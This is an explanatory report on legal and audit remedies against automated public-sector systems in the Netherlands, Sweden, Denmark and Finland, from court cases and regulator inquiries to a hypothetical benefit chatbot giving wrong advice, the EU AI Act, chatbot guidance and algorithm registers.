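People need to understand a score before they can challenge it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the firm had not explained enough, or at least had not properly justified withholding more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, accepted the firm's explanation even though the firm had added nothing to it. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the woman's case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the Austrian judgment.

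An expert appointed by a Vienna court had proposed giving her the formula, the value assigned to each of her characteristics, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The European judges instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement, because most people could not understand them. It may be enough to tell someone how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

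A parent selected for a benefit check would need a better explanation than "your risk score was 0.71", such as "We selected your claim because you applied for nine days this month. We would not have selected it if you had applied for fewer than five." The parent could then check whether nine days was correct and send a doctor's note. The Dutch childcare benefit parents, by contrast, had to guess which document the tax authority wanted.

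The agency may have good reason to withhold a threshold like this one, but the ruling makes a blanket refusal hard to defend. The judges said that a court can examine trade secrets itself and decide how much to disclose. They did not rule on secrecy in fraud control, but the same procedure could work there, and it would have let the judges in the SyRI case examine the protected information.

Such an explanation would not tell a mother whether the model treats women unfairly, because the ruling does not entitle her to error rates by group. The right to this kind of explanation also applies only to people subject to an automated decision, so an agency may not owe her one if it successfully argues that its officials make the decisions.

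### The burden of proof in Gothenburg

In spring 2020 Gothenburg first used an algorithm to assign children to lower secondary schools. The software measured distances in a straight line, although a wide river divides the city. Hundreds of children got places on the opposite bank, some with journeys of an hour. Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who researches digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg, describes the case in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book from the European think tank FEPS. Her son was one of the pupils placed. She writes that four children from the same block were sent to four different schools.

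Kronblad sued in May 2020, asking the administrative court to review the legality of the whole process rather than her son's placement. An individual appeal would have done little to correct the underlying error, because each placement affected the others. A child wrongly sent across the river took a place from a child who lived there, who then had to go elsewhere.

Kronblad argued that software had made the decisions, which Swedish law did not allow in municipalities until July 2022. She also argued that the city had ignored parents' wishes and measured distances incorrectly. According to her article for FEPS (2025), she had asked for the algorithm in about 20 emails but received neither the code nor a formal refusal. The journalist who obtained the source code of Trelleborg's welfare robot had appealed against a refusal. Kronblad had no refusal to appeal against, and instead worked out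 from the placements how the algorithm must have functioned.

The city answered that the software had only supported its officials, but offered no evidence for this. The court still ruled that Kronblad had to prove that the software had made the decisions. It found her analysis insufficient and never asked the city for the algorithm. The administrative court of appeal refused to hear the case.

While Kronblad was trying to take the case to the Supreme Administrative Court, the city's auditors published a report that supported her. They found that the school authority had ignored warnings from headteachers and the software developers about the straight-line distances. It had only spot-checked the results, partly because it worried that staff might be tempted to change individual placements. The person who had formally made the decisions had not seen them, so the city's claim that the software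 was only a support tool is hard to believe. Kronblad submitted the report, but the Supreme Administrative Court also refused to hear the case, without giving specific reasons.

Kronblad wants the law to reverse the burden of proof when someone challenges an algorithm. Swedish courts can already do this to some extent. In another school placement case, the court that had ruled against her said that claimants normally have to prove that a municipal decision is unlawful, but that the burden can shift to the municipality (Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg, 2024). Depending on the decision and the objections, the municipality must be able to show what it based the decision on. The court cited a precedent from 2010, ten years before Kronblad sued, so it could have asked Gothenburg to produce the algorithm in her case without any change in the law. A clear rule would still make the outcome less dependent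 on the judge.

In the SyRI case, the State's secrecy counted against it because it had to justify an interference with private life, whereas in Gothenburg secrecy helped the city because the claimant had to prove what the software did. The burden of proof mattered more than the complexity of the technology, since Gothenburg's algorithm involved no machine learning and its main error was easy to understand with a map.

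Kronblad wanted the court to invalidate the entire process. If she had won, the city would have had to reassign thousands of children, including some who were happy at their schools. That might have been feasible before the autumn term if the court had ruled within weeks, but each month of appeals would have made it harder. By her count, about 700 children had to finish their lower secondary education at the wrong school.

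### An inquiry that ended with the model

A public agency has to answer a regulator's questions, so regulators do not face the same problem of proof. In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority (IMY) wrote to Försäkringskassan about its fraud checks on temporary parental benefit, partly because of the investigation by Lighthouse Reports. In *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY asked whose data the agency used, for what purpose and for how long, and how any AI system selected people. It also asked for the impact assessment, if there was one. IMY planned to follow up with more specific questions about whether the checks were lawful, and warned that it could issue a reprimand, order changes or impose a fine.

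The case never reached that second stage, because the agency withdrew the model roughly six weeks after IMY's letter. In November IMY closed the case, saying that the processing it had meant to examine had ended and that the agency had no current plans to resume it.

The decision does not clear Försäkringskassan. IMY did not rule on whether the model had complied with the GDPR, whether it had discriminated against women or people with a foreign background, or whether its scores were automated decisions under Article 22. It also did not say whether the agency had carried out an impact assessment. The inquiry covered only one benefit, so the decision does not settle whether the agency's other risk profiles are lawful.

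The timing suggests that the inquiry may have contributed to the withdrawal, although the agency gave the AI Act as its reason. IMY's lawyer Måns Lysén said the inquiry was closed because any risks had ceased along with the system, Computer Weekly reported. Closing the inquiry is a reasonable way for a regulator with limited staff to set priorities, but it overlooks the parents the model had already selected. It also lets an agency avoid a ruling by switching off a model once an inquiry begins.

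IMY could have continued its investigation of the old model. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority in 2021 partly for a nationality indicator that the tax authority had stopped using in 2018. Other agencies would also have learned from a Swedish ruling which kinds of selection to avoid.

### Asta and the missing legal basis

Denmark's data protection authority took only two weeks to give an opinion that apparently ended the use of Asta, a machine-learning profiling tool from the company Schultz. Several municipalities had used Asta to estimate how likely newly unemployed people were to need the job centre for a long time. An MP from the left-wing party SF had asked the employment minister about the tool's legal basis in June 2020, according to a later answer published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament. The national employment agency did not ask the data protection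 authority about it until May 2022.

In *Udtalelse vedrørende kommuners hjemmel* (2022), the Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, said that municipalities would have to base their use of Asta on the GDPR's provision for public tasks, which requires a basis in national law. The opinion covered municipalities' legal authority to use the tool, not the accuracy or fairness of its predictions. Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen, an SF politician, later stated in a question published by Folketinget (2023) that Asta had closed because municipalities lacked this authority and jobseekers' consent could not count as voluntary. The concern about consent is reasonable, since someone who depends on a job centre may be afraid to refuse.

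The employment agency also closed the statistical part of a separate national profiling tool. According to a letter to MPs published by Folketinget, the agency found that caseworkers mostly used the questionnaire jobseekers filled in, and that some jobseekers did not realise the statistical part was voluntary. The agency also cited the GDPR's rules against using data for new purposes or collecting more than necessary.

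Legislators can supply a missing legal basis, as Denmark has since done. KL's *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen* describes new rules, dated 1 February 2026, that let municipalities process personal data with AI in employment services. The data protection authority holds that the more intrusive the processing, the clearer the legal basis must be. A tool like Asta may therefore return lawfully even if no one has established whether the original treated jobseekers fairly.

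### What the remedies achieved

| Remedy | Effect on the system | Effect for the people concerned |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI judgment | Ended the system nationally | No compensation; the claimants had not asked for any |
| Gothenburg lawsuit | None | None |
| Swedish inquiry | Försäkringskassan withdrew the model while it was under way | No ruling they could rely on |
| Asta opinion | The tool closed, according to Bech-Nielsen | None reported |
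| Dutch fine over nationality data | Came after the nationality indicator had been dropped | None directly |

Even the most effective of these remedies, the SyRI judgment, came almost two years after the summons. According to Privacy First, Rotterdam and some other municipalities had already stopped using the system in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The court awarded the winning organisations 3,250.51 euros, all for legal costs.

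Some families in Gothenburg got help much sooner, without a judgment. In early summer 2020, after parents had complained and the press had reported the strangest placements, the city admitted breaking its own rule that no child should have to travel more than eight kilometres. It offered to correct the placements of the 450 children affected. The offer excluded children wrongly placed less than eight kilometres away.

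Governments provided large-scale compensation under political pressure. Years after the harm began, the Dutch cabinet set up schemes for the childcare benefit parents and for the students whom DUO had checked. The GDPR also gives people a right to claim compensation in court. A parent whom Försäkringskassan wrongly selected could try to claim it, but she would have to prove the breach herself because IMY never ruled on the model.

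## What duties apply when a chatbot advises but does not decide?

Most protections in administrative law apply only once an authority has made a decision, and a chatbot's answer is not a decision. Dutch law defines a decision as a written ruling by a public authority that has legal consequences. The authority must give reasons for a decision, and a resident can object to it and then go to court. Article 22 of the GDPR also applies only to decisions. Wrong advice from a chatbot about a benefit does not change anyone's rights, so there is nothing to appeal, but a resident who acts on the advice may lose money months later.

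If a municipality reclaims part of a benefit, it has to make a decision, and the recipient can cite the chatbot's answer in an objection. A man whom a chatbot wrongly tells not to apply has no decision to object to. Suppose he has no income and discovers after five months that he was entitled to 1,400 euros a month. Since January 2026, Dutch municipalities have been able to backdate social assistance by up to three months if someone's circumstances call for it, according to Stimulansz's *Handreiking Participatiewet in balans* (2026), a guide written for the municipalities' association VNG. Even if he receives the full three months, he loses 2,800 euros and would probably have to sue in the civil courts to recover it.

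### A gift of 700 euros

In a hypothetical case, a woman lives alone on social assistance. Her brother gave her 900 euros in March 2026, and in September he offers her another 700. She types both amounts into the municipality's chatbot and asks whether she has to report the money. The chatbot tells her she does not. In November the municipality sees the payments on her bank statements, decides that she received 400 euros too much in benefit, and reclaims it.

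The answer would have been correct for the first gift. Since 1 January 2026, gifts of up to 1,200 euros per calendar year have not affected social assistance. This includes cost savings, such as a relative paying someone's energy bill. The limit applies per benefit, so a couple share one allowance. Recipients have to keep count and tell the municipality once the total reaches 1,200 euros. This woman's gifts total 1,600 euros. The municipality could disregard the 400 euros above the limit if it considered this compatible with social assistance, but here it treats them as income for September.

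A chatbot can easily get this wrong because its sources may still include an old policy document from before 2026, when most municipalities set their own limits. The legal categories are also confusing. A bicycle counts as a gift because the recipient could sell it, while groceries count as a cost saving. In Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Werk en Participatie* (2026), the minister acknowledged that recipients find this distinction difficult. The distinction makes no difference below 1,200 euros, which is why the law puts both under one limit. Above that limit, a municipality can exempt a further gift of money in an individual case, but Stimulansz points out that this exemption does not cover cost savings. Food bank parcels never count. If the woman had earned the 700 euros by painting her brother's house, the money would be wages, and she would have to report any amount.

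Municipalities also differ in what they ask recipients to report. One municipality's rules, published in the official municipal gazette, the Gemeenteblad (2026), say recipients need not report gifts while the total stays below the limit. Another municipality also imposes no duty below the limit, but its rules in the Gemeenteblad include a request to report. Stimulansz recommends asking people to report larger amounts, for example from 500 euros, because it can be hard to tell whether a payment is a gift. It warns that a municipality cannot penalise someone for ignoring the request. A good chatbot would have to state both the national rule and the local request, and explain that only the national rule is compulsory.

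### Can the municipality take the money back?

The Participation Act, the Dutch law on social assistance, requires recipients to report facts that they should reasonably understand could affect their benefit. If a recipient breaches this duty and receives too much as a result, the municipality must in principle recover the excess. If the recipient did not breach the duty, the municipality can choose whether to recover the overpayment.

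The woman can therefore argue that she did not breach the duty, because the municipality's own chatbot told her there was nothing to report. Dutch courts weaken this argument by treating the duty as objective, which means a recipient can breach it without being to blame. Blame does matter for a fine, and she has a good case against one. The municipality may also have written to her about the new rules. Stimulansz's *Brief*, a model letter for recipients, gives the limit of 1,200 euros and includes a request to report any single gift above a local amount, such as 500 euros. If she received that letter, the municipality can argue that she should have doubted the chatbot.

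Her second argument is that she had a legitimate expectation. In a 2019 ruling on a roof terrace in Amsterdam, the Council of State set out three steps for judging such claims. The Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for social assistance, uses the same steps.

1. Did the authority make a commitment? Its words or conduct must reasonably have given the person the impression that it had taken a considered position on how it would use its powers in her case. The Council of State put more weight than before on how a reasonable citizen would understand a statement, and less on what the authority had meant by it.
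2. Can the commitment be attributed to the body with the power to decide? It is enough if she could reasonably think that the speaker was expressing that body's view.
3. Should the authority honour the expectation? Conflicting law, the public interest and the interests of third parties can outweigh it. The authority may then have to compensate her for losses she suffered by relying on the commitment.

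The first step is the hardest to apply to a chatbot. General information is not a commitment, so a page stating that small gifts are exempt would not help her. But she gave both amounts in her question and the chatbot's answer addressed them, so it was more like advice from an official at the counter. The municipality can reply that nobody took a considered position, because no official knew about the conversation. But the test depends on how the matter looks to residents, and they cannot see how a municipality produces its answers. Replacing counter staff with software should not reduce what a municipality owes residents.

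The second step should cause her little trouble if the chatbot is on the municipality's website under its name. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot's false statement that a passenger could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned a private company under foreign law, so it is no precedent for a Dutch municipality, but the reasoning about who is speaking would easily apply there too.

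At the third step, letting the woman keep 400 euros would not harm any neighbour. The main obstacle is the law that requires recovery. It has an exception for "urgent reasons", which the courts long reserved for exceptional cases in which repayment would have unacceptable consequences. On 18 April 2024 the Central Appeals Tribunal widened the exception. A municipality now has to consider what caused the overpayment, including its own mistakes, as well as how repayment would affect the person. It also has to consider the nature of the recipient's breach, for example whether she hid the gift deliberately or misunderstood the rule. The tribunal included legitimate expectations among the principles the municipality's decision has to satisfy.

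This is probably her best route. She does not have to use the words "urgent reasons", since the tribunal sets a low threshold for raising the point. The municipality can waive all or part of the debt. It might decide that the chatbot's error and the letter she overlooked each account for half of the problem, and reclaim 200 euros. If the recovery threatens to end a debt relief programme she is in, the municipality has to consider that before deciding.

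Officials may not use this discretion. The minister's letter also describes a study of nine municipalities by the Netherlands Labour Inspectorate, which found that staff did not always take account of people's circumstances when the law allowed them to. Often they lacked the knowledge, time or guidelines to do so. The study looked at applications, but staff who deal with repayments may well have similar problems.

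A bill on enforcement in social security would strengthen her position. According to Stimulansz, municipalities would no longer be allowed to recover overpayments caused by their own errors or slowness, unless the recipient could reasonably have known that she was receiving too much. The lower house passed the bill on 2 July 2026 (Eerste Kamer (2026)), and it is planned to take effect on 1 January 2027. In a case like this one, the woman would argue that the chatbot's error caused the overpayment, and the municipality would argue that her failure to report the gift did. Both are true, and a chatbot's wrong advice will often lead to an overpayment through something the resident then does or fails to do. The courts, or a clear policy from the municipality, would have to settle whether such advice counts as the municipality's error.

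### What she has to prove

The woman has to show it is plausible that the chatbot gave her this answer. Unless she has a screenshot, she needs the chat log. Suppose the conversation took place on 5 September, the municipality deletes logs after three months, as Gorinchem does, and the recovery decision is dated 20 November. She has six weeks to object, until 1 January, but the municipality will delete the log around 5 December, so she should request it as soon as the decision arrives. If the chatbot does not identify its users, she will also need to remember roughly when she asked and in what words.

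She must also show that she gave the relevant facts. If she had typed only "my brother is giving me 700 euros, do I have to report it?", the same answer would have been right for anyone with no other gifts that year. The municipality could say that she left out the 900 euros from March. She could reply that an official would have asked about earlier gifts, but that argument is about how well the municipality guided her and gives her a weaker claim to a commitment.

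If she asks for compensation, she has to show what she would have done with the right answer. Had the chatbot explained the annual limit, she could have asked her brother for 300 euros in September and the other 400 in January. That would have kept her within the limit in both years, provided she received few other gifts in 2027, so her loss is 400 euros. If her brother could only have paid in September, correct advice would have led her to report the gift, and the municipality would have deducted the same 400 euros. In that case the wrong answer caused little harm beyond an unexpected debt, unless she was also fined.

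### The duty to guide

Nordic law puts more weight on what an authority should have told her. The Danish Public Administration Act requires authorities to give necessary guidance and assistance to people who ask about matters within their field. The act formally covers cases that lead to a decision, but principles of good administration extend the duty to other enquiries, so it can still apply to a general question to a chatbot. A Danish authority that has guided someone wrongly should, as far as possible, put her in the position she would have been in with correct guidance. The woman would have to show that the chatbot's advice was wrong and that it made a difference, but not that the chatbot made a commitment.

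Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act requires authorities to give people the help they need to look after their interests, as far as is appropriate given the question, the person's need for help and the authority's work. A municipality that offers only a chatbot to people who cannot read well is unlikely to meet that standard. The Tort Liability Act also gives people a right to compensation for financial loss if an authority negligently gives wrong information or advice and there are special reasons to compensate. The courts consider the kind of advice, how closely it related to the authority's field, and the circumstances in which the authority gave it.

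A claim over the gift question would be strong on the second of these points, because the municipality itself pays the benefit. Negligence is harder to show. If the municipality left an outdated gift policy among the chatbot's documents, it made an ordinary mistake that a court can recognise. But if the documents were correct and the municipality had tested the chatbot carefully, it can argue that one wrong answer does not prove negligence. Residents may face this defence more often when the system is more unpredictable. A fairer rule would hold the municipality responsible for wrong answers about its own benefits even if it was not careless, because it chose the system and can spread the cost.

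Dutch law has traditionally had no equally explicit general duty to guide. Since January 2026 the General Administrative Law Act has required authorities to offer suitable support to people dealing with them. On gifts, Stimulansz writes that municipalities must inform recipients very well about what counts and when to report it. The enforcement bill includes a duty to inform people appropriately, which has its own chapter in Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026), the government's reply to questions from parliament. Such a duty would help the woman most if a wrong answer from a chatbot counted as a failure to inform her. Otherwise, a municipality might fulfil the duty by sending her a correct letter in January, even if its chatbot misled her in September.

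### When the AI Act treats a chatbot as high-risk

The EU's AI Act bans some AI systems and puts its heaviest duties on those it classes as "high-risk". Its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use, or others use on their behalf, to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. High-risk systems need risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. A public body that uses one for these purposes must also assess its effects on fundamental rights.

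A chatbot that explains the gift rule does none of the things on the list. The municipality reclaims the money without using the chatbot. The boundary is less clear when a chatbot applies the rules to individuals.

| What the chatbot does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that people must report gifts once they total 1,200 euros a year | No | It does not evaluate anyone |
| Adds up the gifts a resident mentions and tells her whether to report them | Probably not | It applies a rule to her facts, but about reporting rather than eligibility |
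| Asks about income, savings and household, then estimates whether she qualifies | Arguable | It evaluates eligibility in the ordinary sense, but only to inform her |
| Sends that estimate to a caseworker, or stops her from applying | Very likely | The estimate affects how the municipality handles her claim |

The third case matters most, because a chatbot that asks about someone's household gives better advice than one that recites the limit for single people. Read literally, the entry covers a municipality that offers such a check, since it uses AI to evaluate eligibility. But the reason given for the entry in the act's preamble is the harm that authorities can do when they use AI to determine whether someone gets a benefit, and here the resident can still apply.

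The act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory tasks. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and profiling includes automatically evaluating a person's economic situation from personal data. A municipality that wants to offer a detailed entitlement check should therefore not count on the exemption. It could reduce the legal risk by making the chatbot's advice vaguer, but that would make the advice less useful to residents.

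A system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends for it, as described in the instructions and marketing. A municipality that buys an information chatbot and then uses it to screen applicants can take on the provider's duties.

Someone whom a chatbot wrongly discourages from applying can lose as much as someone whom an official wrongly refuses. There is still a reasonable case for exempting information chatbots from the high-risk duties, because a town the size of Doesburg could hardly carry out all of them for a phone agent that mostly gives opening hours. Leaflets carry no such duties, but a lawyer can read a leaflet before the municipality prints it, whereas a language model writes a new answer each time.

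The high-risk duties were due to apply to benefit systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A municipality that starts screening applications with AI in early 2027 will therefore not yet have to meet these duties, but the GDPR and administrative law already apply.

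The act's disclosure duty applies to ordinary chatbots too, and the omnibus did not postpone it. Since August 2026, providers have had to design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty would not have prevented the mistake about the gift, because the woman may have known that she was talking to a machine. It could weaken her claim if the municipality argues that nobody should rely on a chatbot. A court should be reluctant to accept that argument from a municipality that invites residents to ask a chatbot about their benefits. A specific warning, such as "ask us before you accept a gift of this size", would be a better defence than a standard warning about possible errors.

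### The Dutch draft guidance

The consumer authority ACM and the data protection authority AP published draft guidance on chatbots on 30 November 2026. In October 2025, they had already called on organisations to always offer contact with an employee and to prevent incorrect, evasive or misleading answers (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and ACM* (2025)). When ACM asked for input in spring 2026, it said the guidance was meant for government organisations as well as businesses.

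Under the draft's five principles, listed in Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* (2026), organisations should make clear that people are talking to a chatbot, make it accessible to everyone, provide correct information, offer effective contact with an employee when needed, and monitor the risks. The regulators are stricter on the first principle than many organisations may expect. Human names can mislead people, as can terms such as "virtual assistant" or an animation that suggests typing. Two thirds of the Dutch chatbots examined had a human name. Wijchen's Robin and Doesburg's Iris have such names, although Iris introduces itself as AI. According to Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026), the draft suggests a notice beside the text box that stays visible throughout the conversation.

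The regulators give the example of people with debts, whose problems can pile up if they get an unclear answer about a bill or a benefit. Questions about debt, illness, death or divorce should go straight to a person. For other questions, letting people choose between the chatbot and an employee at the start is the most customer-friendly option. Alternatively, the chat can include a button for reaching an employee, and the chatbot should transfer people after a few failed attempts to interpret their question. Employees do not have to be available day and night, but people should get an answer within a reasonable time.

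None of these triggers would have applied to the gift question, which mentions no debt or illness and which the chatbot answered confidently. The woman would have needed the third principle, correct information. The draft's weakness is that residents cannot enforce this principle, because the guidance is not binding and nobody can be fined simply for ignoring it.

It does build on binding rules, but several of these apply to businesses. For example, companies that sell online must give customers a phone number and email address, and online platforms may not rely entirely on automated contact points. A municipality that pays social assistance is not selling anything, so its duty to follow the principle on human contact rests more on administrative law and good practice than on the consumer rules. The AP can still act if a municipal chatbot processes personal data unlawfully. Organisations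 and members of the public can comment until 11 January 2027, and municipalities could use that time to ask which parts the regulators consider compulsory for them.

### Finland put the route to a person into law

Finland regulates automated advice by statute. Its Administrative Procedure Act requires authorities to answer people's questions, give them free of charge the advice they need to deal with an administrative matter, and protect their legitimate expectations. In May 2023, Finland added rules on automation to several laws, including its law on digital public services. An authority that gives advice through an automated service must tell users that they are communicating with a machine, and users must also be able to get advice from a person.

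These requirements resemble two of the five Dutch principles, but they legally bind Finnish authorities. If a Finnish authority closed its phone line and left only a chatbot, a resident could complain to the Parliamentary Ombudsman that the authority was breaking the law. In the Netherlands, a resident could complain to the National Ombudsman but would have to rely on more general standards.

The Finnish reform treats decisions more strictly than advice. An authority may automate a decision only by following processing rules that people wrote in advance, and it must leave any part that requires case-by-case judgement to an official. A language model does not work from such rules, so the authority could not use one to decide the woman's benefit. The model could still tell her that she had nothing to report. Finnish law would entitle her to ask a person the same question, but she had no reason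 to do so after the chatbot's answer.

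## What have auditors and public registers achieved?

A resident who believes a chatbot's wrong answer has no reason to complain, so someone else has to look for the error. Public auditors can do that without waiting for a complaint or lawsuit. Dutch auditors have repeatedly found that authorities had too little control over their software, and some authorities then stopped using a system. But most of these audits examined rules, contracts and security rather than results, and the public register of algorithms is far from complete.

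### How an audit proceeds

The Dutch method comes from *Understanding algorithms* (2021), for which the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, asked every ministry for examples of its algorithms and studied three in detail. Most of the examples were simple, such as software that sends letters automatically. The audit office concluded that algorithms that predict or recommend were still under development and had so far had limited impact on private citizens. That was too reassuring, since the childcare benefit model had scored applications from 2013 until July 2020. Asking ministries for examples leaves the auditor dependent on what they choose to mention.

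The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) tested nine algorithms in its next audit, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). The auditors chose systems that strongly affected people or businesses and that they thought most likely to have problems. They also wanted a mix of policy fields and techniques. Every system had to be in use, which ruled out pilots and the childcare model. The auditors note that the results therefore do not describe government software as a whole.

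According to AlgorithmWatch, the Swedish National Audit Office mapped automated decision-making at national agencies in 2019, then decided to review the decisions that directly affect citizens. The office's 2020 report concluded that automation had made the work more efficient but that the agencies' control and follow-up were inadequate.

Auditors also need norms to judge a system against. The Dutch framework covers governance, model and data, privacy, IT management and ethics. The Court of Audit took its questions from existing laws, guidelines and standards, so an agency cannot easily dismiss a bad result as the auditors' opinion.

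The auditors then ask for evidence and test the agency's controls, the measures that limit known risks. One control is to let only a few employees change the code that assesses state pension claims. An auditor can compare who has access with who needs it. If 40 people have access and 6 need it, the control has failed, even if nobody has misused their access.

For each main element of the framework, the auditors judged how much risk remained after the agency's measures. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one element. The auditors sent a draft to the state secretary for digitisation and published the report in May 2022 with a summary of her reply. A parliamentary committee then sent her questions, which she answered that October (Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022)).

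### Three passes and six failures

| Result | What the algorithms do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Assess medical fitness to drive; match traffic fines to addresses; send municipalities alerts about social assistance | The agencies had measures against all the main risks |
| Failed | Assess claims for housing benefit, state pensions and covid support for businesses | The agencies could not show that only the right staff had access |
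| Failed on several points | Check passport photos; forecast crime; search for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Problems included missing bias checks, weak IT management and poor agreements with suppliers |

Six of the nine algorithms failed the audit, but that figure does not show how many produced wrong results. The housing benefit algorithm failed mainly on IT management, and the auditors did not report that it paid people the wrong amounts. A pass does not prove that the results are right, either. The agency that sends municipalities alerts about social assistance passed, but the audit does not report how often those alerts were wrong.

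The report does show why errors could go unnoticed. Most of the organisations did not check for bias, and they did not always have the expertise to do so. In mass processing, staff often assumed that a system worked properly if it produced no error messages. But if, for example, 10,000 applications enter a system and 9,990 decisions come out, the software may report nothing unusual. Comparing the two totals would show that ten applications received no decision.

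The agency that paid covid support used past experience to improve its algorithm, but it did not analyse the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. It therefore could not tell whether it was approving and refusing the right applications.

After the audit, the state secretary asked the ministries to have their own IT and privacy officers assess whether the six algorithms that had failed it could stay in use. Based on those assessments, she allowed the organisations to keep using the algorithms while they fixed the problems. This was quick, but it relied on officials inside the organisations that the auditors had just criticised. Several organisations disputed the findings, and in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit calls the responses of the police and the migration service particularly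 worrying. The auditors could ask the responsible minister to intervene but could not order either organisation to change anything.

### Rotterdam's second warning

Rotterdam's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the city's welfare fraud model in 2021. *Gekleurde technologie*, its report, found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms and nobody with overall responsibility for them. Nobody could trace how the developers had made ethical choices about the welfare model, and people called in for a new investigation could not find out what part the model had played in that decision. The auditors warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and lead to biased results. They also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods.

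The city executive accepted all six recommendations. It switched the model off immediately, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, and set up internal supervision. In 2024 a follow-up audit, which the city council had requested, was milder but still critical. The auditors identified more than 60 algorithms that might be risky, some of them very advanced. That September the city's register listed 20 algorithms, 8 of them as high-risk. The auditors called internal supervision weak and objected that officials, rather than politicians, were deciding how much risk was acceptable. The city had also not yet kept its promise to involve residents in developing algorithms.

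A later policy framework from Gemeente Rotterdam addresses some of this. It refers to a set of values for political choices, and the city promises to publish the practical guidelines officials must follow. The first audit had helped end one harmful model, but three years later the city still had no complete list of the others.

### Checking documents or checking results

The Rotterdam auditors identified the literacy proxy but did not measure its effect on people's scores. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model, training data and code, which let its reporters test how single characteristics changed the score. By examining the organisation, the auditors learned that nobody at the city had overall responsibility for its algorithms, which the reporters' tests could not have shown.

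Checking an algorithm's calculations can reveal errors, as an inspection of the Dutch probation service did. The service uses algorithms in about 44,000 cases a year to estimate whether someone will reoffend, and judges use its reports when deciding on sentences and early release. In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors reported that one algorithm, Oxrec, had used the wrong formulas since 2018. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) explains that the formulas for suspects and convicted people had been swapped. The algorithm also ignored serious psychological problems and mishandled drug use. In most cases, it underestimated the risk. The service stopped using the systems while it examined its use of risk assessment.

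Researchers had warned the ministry in 2020 that Oxrec's use of postcodes could lead to indirect ethnic profiling. The service considered this and kept the variable. But debating which variables are acceptable will not reveal that the software applies the wrong formula to them. An inspector can find that error by calculating one suspect's score by hand and comparing it with the software's result.

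Examining documents and access rights can reveal harm that a test of an algorithm's results would miss. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits agency has used an algorithm, *Persoonlijk begeleiden* ("personal guidance"), to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. The agency offers them help with reporting changes in time, and more than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. A test of the results might well have been favourable, since the algorithm had found most of the parents who accepted. But in May 2025 the Court of Audit reported that the agency's abuse investigators could read the notes of parents' conversations with their advisers. A parent who told an adviser that she had misunderstood a rule could therefore have supplied evidence against herself. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), citing an investigation by de Volkskrant, reports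 that the agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not registered it.

| Check | What it revealed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam audit, 2021 | No overall responsibility, untraceable choices, a possible proxy | How much the proxy changed people's scores |
| Reporters' tests of the Rotterdam model, 2023 | Characteristics that raised the score | How often the scores were wrong |
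| Probation inspection, 2026 | Swapped formulas and missing factors | Whether anyone had left prison too early or received a longer sentence |
| Audit of *Persoonlijk begeleiden*, 2025 | Investigators' access to confidential conversations | Whether investigators used the notes against parents |

A chatbot's documents and its answers both need checking. An auditor can read its contract, privacy assessment and list of sources without noticing that it gives couples the income limit for single people. Asking the chatbot 200 questions could expose that mistake, but would not show who can read residents' conversations. A review before launch can stop a bad plan, but the reviewers have no real conversations to examine. Gemeente.nu reports, for instance, that an ethics committee in Groningen found that the municipality's planned use of generative AI conflicted with its own values.

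### A growing register with empty fields

The national Algorithm Register grew by 37 per cent, from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,421 in April 2026, according to its *Dashboard* (2026). By April, 507 organisations had joined, with an average of fewer than three descriptions each. Some small bodies may have no more than that to report, but the Rotterdam auditors found over 60 possibly risky algorithms in one city.

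The Court of Audit found a much larger gap in central government in 2024. Only 5 per cent of the 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested were in the register (DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024)). The total includes experiments, which an authority might reasonably leave out. But even if all the registered systems were among the 120 in regular use, the register would have covered only 18 per cent of those. Authorities had not properly assessed the risks of about half of the 433.

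Outsiders can still use the register as a starting point. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025) used it with other public documents to examine how the ten largest municipalities comply with the GDPR. A resident of Gorinchem can also look up how long she has to request her chatbot conversation, but an entry is useful to her only if the municipality fills in such details.

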